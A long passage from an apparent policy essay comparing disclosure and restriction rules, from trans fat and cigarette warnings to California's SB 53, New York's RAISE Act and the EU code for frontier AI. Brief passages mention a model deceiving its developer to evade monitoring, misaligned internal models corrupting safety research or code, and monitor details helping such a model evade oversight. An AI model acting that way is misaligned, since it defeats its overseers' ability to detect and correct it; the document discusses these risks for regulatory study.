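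Restrepo and Rieger (2016), in *Denmark's Policy on Artificial Trans Fat and Cardiovascular Disease*, compared Denmark with a weighted average of other countries chosen to match its earlier trend in deaths from cardiovascular disease. Over the three years after Denmark limited artificial trans fat, it had about 14 fewer of these deaths per 100,000 people each year than the comparison predicted. The death rate was already falling steeply because of better treatment and healthier habits, so the estimate depends on how well the comparison predicts the decline Denmark would have had without the limit.

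Hyseni and colleagues estimated that labelling cut trans fat intake by around 0.8 grams a day and compulsory reformulation by about 2.4 grams. The two figures come from different places with different starting levels, so the threefold difference is not a reliable measure of how much stronger the restriction is. The 2.4 figure also matches the one from the New York receipts study, which measured grams per purchase, not per day.

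In the United States, the FDA proposed removing partially hydrogenated oils in November 2013, more than four years before its ban took effect. The FDA's *Trans Fat* gives January 1, 2021 as the final compliance date, after which older stock also had to be off the market. Consumption had already fallen greatly by 2013, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that year that removing the remaining oils could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. The World Health Organization now recommends that countries adopt either a 2% limit on trans fat or a ban on the oils, according to *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic* (2026).

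### Credit card fees and repayment warnings

Congress used both disclosure and restriction for credit cards in the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009, or CARD Act. The law limited some fees and, at about the same time, made banks print new information on monthly statements.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, estimated the two effects separately using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. They estimated what would have happened without the act by looking at small-business cards, which it didn't cover and which had followed the same trends as consumer cards before the act.

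| | Limits on fees | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February and August 2010 | February 2010 |
| Requirement | Consent before charging a fee for exceeding the credit limit; most late fees no higher than $25 | The cost of making only minimum payments, and the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months |
| Estimated saving for borrowers | $11.9 billion a year | At most $57 million a year |

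The fee limits saved about 200 times as much as the disclosure. People with credit scores below 660 gained about $58 per account each year, compared with about $8 for everyone else.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the money by charging more interest, as critics had expected them to. They also found no fall in lending. However, they had less than two years of data from after the act, and their estimates are imprecise enough that banks could have recovered up to 61% of the lost fees. Even then, borrowers would have saved about $4.6 billion a year.

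The disclosure had very little effect. The share of accounts on which customers paid at about the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Some of these customers may even have slowed their payments, because the median account was already on course to be paid off in 15 months. Many people who banked online probably never saw the disclosure, since they had to open the full statement to find it.

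However, the disclosure was meant to reduce interest, while the limits reduced fees. It would be fairer to compare the fee limits with a disclosure about fees, and there is some evidence on that. From 2010, banks also had to show customers their total fees for the year so far, much as Bar-Gill and Ferrari had proposed. If this had made people more careful, late payments should have become rarer on consumer cards than on business cards. Instead, customers paid late about as often as before, and each late payment cost them less.

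The biggest saving for people with low credit scores came from a rule that let banks charge customers for going over their credit limit only if they had agreed to such fees in advance. Although this wasn't quite a ban, the fees almost disappeared, and banks mostly kept processing the transactions without charging for them. Congress had protected customers who did nothing, including those who would never have read a disclosure, while still letting others agree to the fees.

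A fee limit can lower the total cost of a card only if competition between banks is imperfect and customers partly overlook the fee. If customers considered every fee, banks could cut one and raise another by the same amount without losing business. The limit therefore worked partly because of the same inattention that makes a price list ineffective.

An early draft of the study gave larger savings, $20.8 billion and $74 million, in a similar ratio. Loewenstein and colleagues quote these earlier figures.

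### Cigarette warnings

The first American cigarette warning was weaker than the one regulators had planned. In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, issued a rule that would have required a warning about death from cancer on packets and in advertisements.

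In 1965 Congress overrode a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that would have required health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. The new law required packets to carry a one-line warning from January 1966, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It also stopped the FTC and the states from requiring any health warning in cigarette advertisements until mid-1969.

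Smoking in the United States barely changed, going from about 4,260 cigarettes per adult in 1965 to 4,290 in 1966 and 4,280 in 1967, according to the Department of Agriculture. The Surgeon General's report seems to have had more effect, since consumption fell by about 150 cigarettes per adult in 1964, though part of that fall soon reversed.

The next few years make it harder to claim that restrictions work better than information. From 1967, broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements also had to give airtime to antismoking messages, and by 1970 consumption had fallen to about 3,990 cigarettes per adult a year. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Because stations no longer had to air antismoking messages, most of those disappeared too, and by 1973 consumption had risen to about 4,150.

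James Hamilton estimated in *The Demand for Cigarettes* (1972) that the antismoking messages had reduced smoking by much more than cigarette advertising had increased it. If so, restricting the advertising backfired, because it also removed the messages. Taxes and incomes also changed in these years, so total cigarette consumption alone can't show whether this happened.

The warning did not disclose what the companies knew. In 1954 they had published a statement in hundreds of newspapers denying there was proof that smoking causes lung cancer. A senior lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine is addictive, but company heads still denied this to Congress in 1994. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about disease, addiction and low-tar cigarettes.

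Requiring companies to publish their internal research would have been very different from requiring them to print a sentence written by the government. Lawsuits eventually made the internal documents public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on the history of consumer products and energy to argue that regulators should use an industry's expertise but have independent ways to verify its safety claims.

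Even the tar figures, which did let smokers compare brands, misled people. A machine measured the tar, but people who switched to low-tar brands took deeper puffs or covered the air holes in the filter. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the design changes used to lower tar figures had done much to reduce disease.

The warning also helped companies in court. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court decided that the federal warning law, as amended in 1969, blocked smokers from suing over the lack of clearer warnings in later advertisements. Smokers could still sue for fraud.

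Adult smoking fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, but so many measures overlapped that nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. The effect of price is the easiest to measure. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically cuts consumption by about 4%, according to a 2011 review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency. Both taxes and lawsuits raised prices. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards. They immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a packet.

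Better warnings seem to help somewhat. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Noel Brewer and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that put either pictures of the harm or the usual text on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of the smokers who got pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those who got text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group. Congress ordered picture warnings in 2009, but the industry's lawsuits were still keeping them off American packs in 2025.

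### California's Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It lets a company sell a product that exposes people to a listed chemical as long as the company warns them. The list has over 900 entries, all of which the state has linked to cancer or reproductive harm. A company can skip the warning if it shows the exposure is low enough, which for a carcinogen means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

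This exemption makes the law work partly like a performance standard. A manufacturer can either meet the limit or print a warning. The penalty for doing neither is up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private groups can sue on the public's behalf, keep a quarter of the penalty, and recover their legal fees.

Critics complain that the warnings are everywhere and tell people very little. Printing a warning costs much less than testing a product or losing a lawsuit, so a cautious company may warn about a trivial exposure or one that doesn't exist. Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Consumer Warning Labels Aren't Working* (2016) that such labels fail to separate large risks from small ones. A shopper who sees the same words on a car park and a handbag can't tell which exposure is worse.

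Newer research suggests that the law can still affect manufacturers. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States following Enactment of California's Proposition 65* (2024), by Kristin Knox and colleagues, analyzes blood and urine samples from a national health survey. For eleven chemicals, the researchers could compare samples from before and after California listed them. Levels of most of these chemicals fell after listing, both in California and in the rest of the country.

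One would expect a national fall if companies changed the product everywhere instead of making a separate version for California, but also if the law did nothing and companies were responding to the same scientific findings that led California to list the chemical. Federal rules also changed in these years.

Interviews with companies give some support to the idea that Proposition 65 caused part of the decline. In 2025, researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, an American research group, and the University of California, Berkeley, published interviews with 32 people at large manufacturers and retailers. Of these, 78% said the law had led their companies to reformulate products, and 63% said the changes had reached products sold outside California. However, companies willing to discuss toxic chemicals with researchers may well be better than average.

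Reformulation doesn't always make a product safer. Knox and colleagues found that levels of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, fell by 15% after California listed it, while levels of bisphenol S, a closely related substitute that may be just as harmful, rose by 20%. California listed bisphenol S in December 2023. A ban on bisphenol A alone would have encouraged the same substitution.

There can be too many warnings even if they lead companies to reformulate products. A company may remove a chemical because it fears a lawsuit or because a retailer doesn't want the warning on its shelves, even if shoppers ignore the warning. But if warnings become so common that retailers stop caring, *L* will fall and companies will have less reason to reformulate. A rule that began in 2025, with a three-year transition, requires even the short version of the warning to name at least one chemical. That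 makes the hazard easier to look up, but the warning still doesn't say how large the exposure is.

Courts can also block mandatory warnings when experts disagree about the hazard. In 2025 a federal court in California barred the state from requiring cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food. The court held that the state couldn't force companies to print such a disputed claim.

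### Whether disclosure helped or delayed restriction

Disclosure came closest to being enough on its own with packaged food. Trans fat had workable substitutes, the label gave a figure that shoppers and campaigners could compare, and most of the fall in consumption came before the national ban. But manufacturers also had reason to fear a restriction. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American campaign group, had asked the FDA to remove the oils in 2004, before the label took effect, and New York restricted them two years later. Nobody knows how much trans fat firms would have removed if they had been sure they would only ever have to label it.

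The label also made the ban easier. By 2013, many manufacturers had already found and paid for substitutes, so a ban would cost them little. Researchers could use the figures on the packets to identify the products that hadn't changed.

Something similar may have happened with chlorinated tris, a flame retardant in furniture foam. California added it to the Proposition 65 list in 2011 and revised its furniture fire standard in 2013 so that manufacturers could meet it without such chemicals. The state then banned most flame retardants in new sofas and children's products from 2020. These steps came too close together to tell how much the warning contributed.

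The history of trans fat also gives some support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry that disclosure displaces better regulation. Denmark's limit was in force two years before the American label. The FDA's 2015 order was partly a response to petitions from outside the agency, one of them filed in 2004. If the estimate of up to 7,000 deaths a year was roughly right, the delay led to many deaths. But it is unclear whether the FDA could have won support for a ban in 2006, when far more products contained the oils.

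There is much less doubt that disclosure delayed further regulation of cigarettes, because Congress wrote the delay into the law. The 1965 act required a mild warning on packets and, for more than three years, barred state and federal regulators from requiring one in advertisements. The trans fat labeling rule did not stop cities from restricting the oils, and New York restricted them within a year of the label's introduction.

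## What AI developers must publish about their safety practices

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill that would have barred AI developers from releasing a model if it carried an unreasonable risk of disaster. The final laws in both states mainly require developers to publish how they manage that risk. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. Under the European Union's code, developers give most of the detail to regulators instead of publishing it.

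### The bill California vetoed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's public database of AI laws, a developer could not release such a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

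This was a performance standard with no numerical threshold, so a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable and whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The court could have compared the developer's safety plan with those of rivals that had similar models.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish their safety plans and the results of a yearly outside audit, both with some redactions, and to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

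Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even for basic functions, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. The bill might therefore make the public feel safer than it was. But Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, and he wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that AI companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and seldom serve the public.

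Newsom's objections to which models SB 1047 covered would apply equally to a disclosure law or a ban, and SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold. The bigger change was that SB 53 demanded less of the developers it covered.

### Why the California report favoured disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked three research leaders to propose a better approach. Their group published its report (Bommasani et al.) in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill, but SB 53 follows much of its "trust but verify" reasoning.

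Legislators have little evidence about AI risks, so they may write useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. Disclosure is attractive because it produces evidence that later laws can use, whether the risks turn out to be large or small. Developers hold most of the existing evidence and share little of it. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 47% for risks, 31% for the measures taken against them, and 15% for the effects of models once people were using them.

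Under the slogan "trust but verify", developers are trusted because they understand their technology much better than officials do, and their claims are verified because companies in other industries have abused the same advantage. ExxonMobil, for instance, publicly called projections of global warming speculative while its own researchers modelled it fairly accurately. Bommasani and colleagues want independent checks on companies' claims and protection for outside researchers, since developers' terms of service often forbid safety research and anyone who does it anyway may lose access to the model.

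The report argues that publication needn't cost much, because companies already produce most of this information for themselves, and that facts competitors already know aren't much of a trade secret. Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish a lot and change nothing. The report responds that journalists, academics and campaign groups need the information because they are often the first to notice harm from a technology. It therefore relies on these groups more than on customers, which seems right, since nobody can protect themselves from an AI-assisted pandemic by changing which chatbot they use.

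The comparison with tobacco and oil companies is a weaker part of the argument. Those companies had damning research that a law could have forced them to publish. Bommasani and colleagues accept that AI developers don't fully understand the risks of their own models. Making a developer publish everything it knows won't help much if nobody has run the important tests.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

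The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside the definition.

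| What the developer produces | Which developers | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Reviewed at least yearly | The public |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large | In the same report | The public |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier | Within 15 days of discovery | State emergency office |
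| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | State emergency office |

The safety framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, and how it prevents theft of unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Another topic is the use of outside assessors. The law doesn't require developers to hire any, so a developer could apparently cover this topic by saying that it uses none.

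A basic transparency report requires only simple information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They can put all of this in a system card. A developer has to publish a report only if it makes the model available to somebody else, not if it keeps the model for its own use.

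Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety plans on request. SB 53 has no such provision, though the Attorney General could presumably demand the unredacted plans in a lawsuit.

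Developers must report critical safety incidents, but all categories except one require actual harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

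The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to earlier, broader drafts of the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to cover only those that cause harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also moved risk assessments for internal use from the public documents to the confidential ones. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

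The public will learn little from the confidential reports, because reports on both incidents and internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. Carbon and workplace disclosures seem to have worked partly because readers could tell which company or plant was responsible, which the summary won't show.

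### How far a developer is bound by what it publishes

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the developer wants to release it with weak safeguards. Under SB 1047, a court would have asked whether the risk was unreasonable, while under SB 53 it would look at the developer's published framework. The release would be a violation if the developer had committed to not releasing such a model without strong safeguards, but probably not if it had committed only to weighing the risks against the benefits.

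The developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. The literal wording would let a company drop a commitment, release the model the next day and announce the change a few weeks later. It would be hard to do this quietly, though, because the transparency report is due by the time of release and must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

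Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that never published its transparency report doesn't seem to face a penalty under it.

The whistleblower rules may be more useful than the fine, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a company is following its own procedures. The rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the rules don't protect them if they talk to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company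 must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, and that an AI company can break its own safety policy without breaking the law. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a violation of the statute.

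SB 53 also avoids one of the worst features of the American cigarette warnings, which was that they helped companies defend themselves in court. It adds to any duties developers have under other laws and leaves existing legal remedies in place. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, even if the developer published everything SB 53 requires.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that the Californian approach lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to check their claims. SB 53 clearly does the first, but the second description is generous because the statute doesn't provide for inspections or audits. Singer and colleagues do say that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious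 incidents. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained that the original version would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original text with one much closer to SB 53. Hochul signed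 it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning facts that make this reasonable to believe, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Repeat violations can cost $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's wording should make a vague framework harder to defend.

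New York also has a dedicated regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services called DIGIT. It will run the scheme and can write rules, so it may be able to require more detail without new legislation. DIGIT opened an online portal for developers on November 10, 2026, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act. A state-backed centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks.

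Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of costs. A developer seems to meet this licence-like requirement by filing and paying, however dangerous its model is.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it also requires yearly independent audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53. The audits should make it much harder for a developer to publish a framework and ignore it. They do less about weak frameworks, since a company that has promised little can easily show an auditor that it kept its promises.

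Some New York legislators want to address both problems. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Another Gounardes bill with the same title concerns outside verifiers who would check that a developer follows its framework. The developer would hire the verifier, as is normal for company audits, but this gives the verifier a reason to be lenient.

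### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies more widely. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they are meeting these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but those that don't sign it must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

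Under the safety chapter, developers write a framework and a report on each model, much as in California, but send them to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Their first report on a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

The code is therefore closer to confidential reporting than SB 53 is. An official at the EU's AI Office may see a fairly full account of a model's risks while a journalist gets a summary or nothing. Confidential reporting works better than publication if the office has enough specialists to judge what it receives, and worse if the most useful critics are outside government.

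Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This limits their conduct, although each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The penalties are much larger than in America. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $300 million.

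### Attempts to override the state laws

Developers that work across the United States would prefer one set of rules, and some politicians want very few rules at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also ties some federal funding to states' compliance. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the courts, Congress, and how much states want the money.

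SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The state's emergency office can also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's, if the federal rules are about as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53.

Other federal bills would go further than the state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from the same year, would protect staff who report AI risks. By late November 2026 the incoming majorities in Congress were promising to legislate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *New York Attorney General Establishes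 First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The firm described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard in the meantime.

### Proposals that differ from the laws

Some of the ideas behind SB 53 came from people who had disagreed about SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, had criticised that bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had criticised OpenAI for opposing it. In October 2024 they jointly proposed four measures in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an article for Time:

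- Developers should tell the public when a model in development first shows a major new capability.
- They should publish the goals and rules that they train their models to follow.
- They should publish their reasons for thinking that a model is safe, along with the risks they see.
- The law should protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 requires the fourth and part of the third. It doesn't require the first, and that omission could matter a lot if developers use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. It doesn't require the second either, so a developer can comply without saying what it trained its model to do.

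In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, others in the industry and civil society. Limiting who receives the information makes sense when it would be dangerous to publish. If a developer finds a reliable way to get weapons advice out of its model, other developers need to know so that they can test their own models, while a public notice would mostly help people who want the advice.

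Anthropic's proposal of July 2025, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, is the closest to SB 53. Large developers would publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, and wanted to keep the rules light so they could change with the science. It already published both kinds of document, as did several rivals, so such a law would require little change from Anthropic and mainly affect developers that published less. This suggests that the proposal was designed to make current good practice compulsory rather than to improve on it, though that isn't a reason to reject the idea.

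In its August 2026 blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed minimum safety standards as well as disclosure duties. A developer could then no longer satisfy the law by publishing a framework that committed it to almost nothing. But disclosure had appealed to legislators partly because they didn't have to know what counts as adequate safety. To enforce minimum standards, a regulator would have to decide, for example, which tests are good enough to show that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon, and what a developer must do if its model fails them.

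## Disclosing where and how AI systems are deployed

Tests can show what an AI model is able to do, but the harm it does also depends on where and how people use it. Newsom raised this point when he vetoed SB 1047.

Suppose a bank uses the same model for two jobs.

| | Answering questions about fees | Paying refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ten trained employees | Any customer |
| Task | Draft replies to emails | Decide on refund requests |
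| Tools | None | Access to the payment system |
| Autonomy | Stops after each draft | Works through hundreds of requests overnight |
| Human review | An employee reads every draft | An employee checks a sample the next week |
| Safeguards | A filter for rude language | A cap on each refund and an alarm for unusual patterns |

An employee can fix a mistake in a draft with a minute of editing. In the refund job, a customer who found a way to fool the model could take money all night. The refund job is riskier even though it has more safeguards, so a published list of safeguards is of little use without the other five facts. Together, the six facts describe a deployment setting.

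California already regulates one kind of AI based on how companies use it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a model counts as a companion chatbot if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, unless a company uses it only for customer service. The law puts its duties on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to users, which may not have trained the model.

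Deployment settings are harder to track than models, because a company can give an existing model a new tool in an afternoon. A system card published at release may soon be out of date.

### How developers use their own models

Outsiders know least about how AI companies use AI internally. Developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research. If such a model were misaligned, pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, it could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of later models. SB 53's confidential summaries and the European code both touch on internal use, but neither specifies which facts about it a developer should disclose.

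*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap. It defines an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples are AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models.

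Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Charnock and colleagues dropped that condition because a model on sale to the public may also write the code that trains its successor. They think that, for most purposes, how much freedom the model has inside the company matters more than whether outsiders can use it too.

They sort the facts they want into four categories:

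| Category | Sample questions | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Is the internal model a variant of a public one? How well does it do on tests of AI research skills? | How fast the company's AI is improving |
| Usage | Which tasks does it do? Does it work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | How much damage an accident could do |
| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor it? Have staff tested whether it can fool the monitors? | Whether the precautions match the risk |
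| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Roughly how many employees have access? | Who controls the model and who would respond to a problem |

Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. The share of computing power used by internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, and a list of tasks could reveal how it builds its products. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish broad summaries and delay the most sensitive facts. Some companies already publish such information. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic has reported that its staff became about four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model.

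Security is a more serious worry, because a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually describe how they train a model to behave well without creating this risk. For safeguards that catch bad behaviour, they propose that companies publish a general or redacted account and give the details to trusted outsiders.

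Disclosure might also speed up competition. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to move theirs too. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures only to regulators, or to outsiders who have signed non-disclosure agreements. This would keep the figures from rivals, but also from independent researchers who could use them to estimate how quickly AI is taking over AI research.

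Companies may also fear embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues treat this fear mostly as a problem to reduce, and suggest that confidential reviews would make companies more open. But without the threat of embarrassment, a company that rarely checks its models' work faces no consequences unless the regulator acts.

METR, a research group that tests frontier models, has warned that companies may avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to publish what they find. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model avoid testing their products for the same reason.

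### What the public can do with a summary

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general report and give more detail to regulators and trusted evaluators. They prefer a separate report on internal use to a section in a system card, because internal research continues between releases. Companies would report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever came first. For now, each company would decide which facts to make public.

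In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. A company with weak safeguards has the most to gain from interpreting such an exception broadly.

Suppose two developers announce that they monitor their internal models and that experts review important changes. At one, experts read 90% of the changes that models make to the training code, and in tests the monitors catch nearly every attempt to fool them. At the other, experts read 5% and the monitors miss half. If these figures are confidential, the public can't tell the companies apart, and the safer one gets no credit. The companies also can't compare themselves with each other, as firms in the carbon studies did.

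Charnock and colleagues especially want companies to disclose the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They expect this to place little burden on companies. A company could raise the share by having staff glance at more changes, so it would also help to know how many faults the reviewers found. But Charnock and colleagues think the fault count may belong in private reports, because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

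Public pressure can still affect the things people can see. Journalists and employees can ask why a company publishes no report on internal use, or why it doesn't let outsiders check its report. They could also respond to an evaluator's published verdict without seeing the evidence behind it, as diners do with a hygiene grade, but they would depend on the evaluator being strict.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

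Lawmakers have been most willing to require a much simpler disclosure, that a chatbot isn't human. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose this before a user first gains access, again if the user returns after more than a week, and whenever the user asks, according to Sheppard's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted At Mental Health Chatbots And Generative AI* (2025).

California's SB 243 combines notices with rules about conduct. The operator of a companion chatbot must:

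- tell users that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
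- maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services, and publish details of it
- report every year from July 2027 to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online

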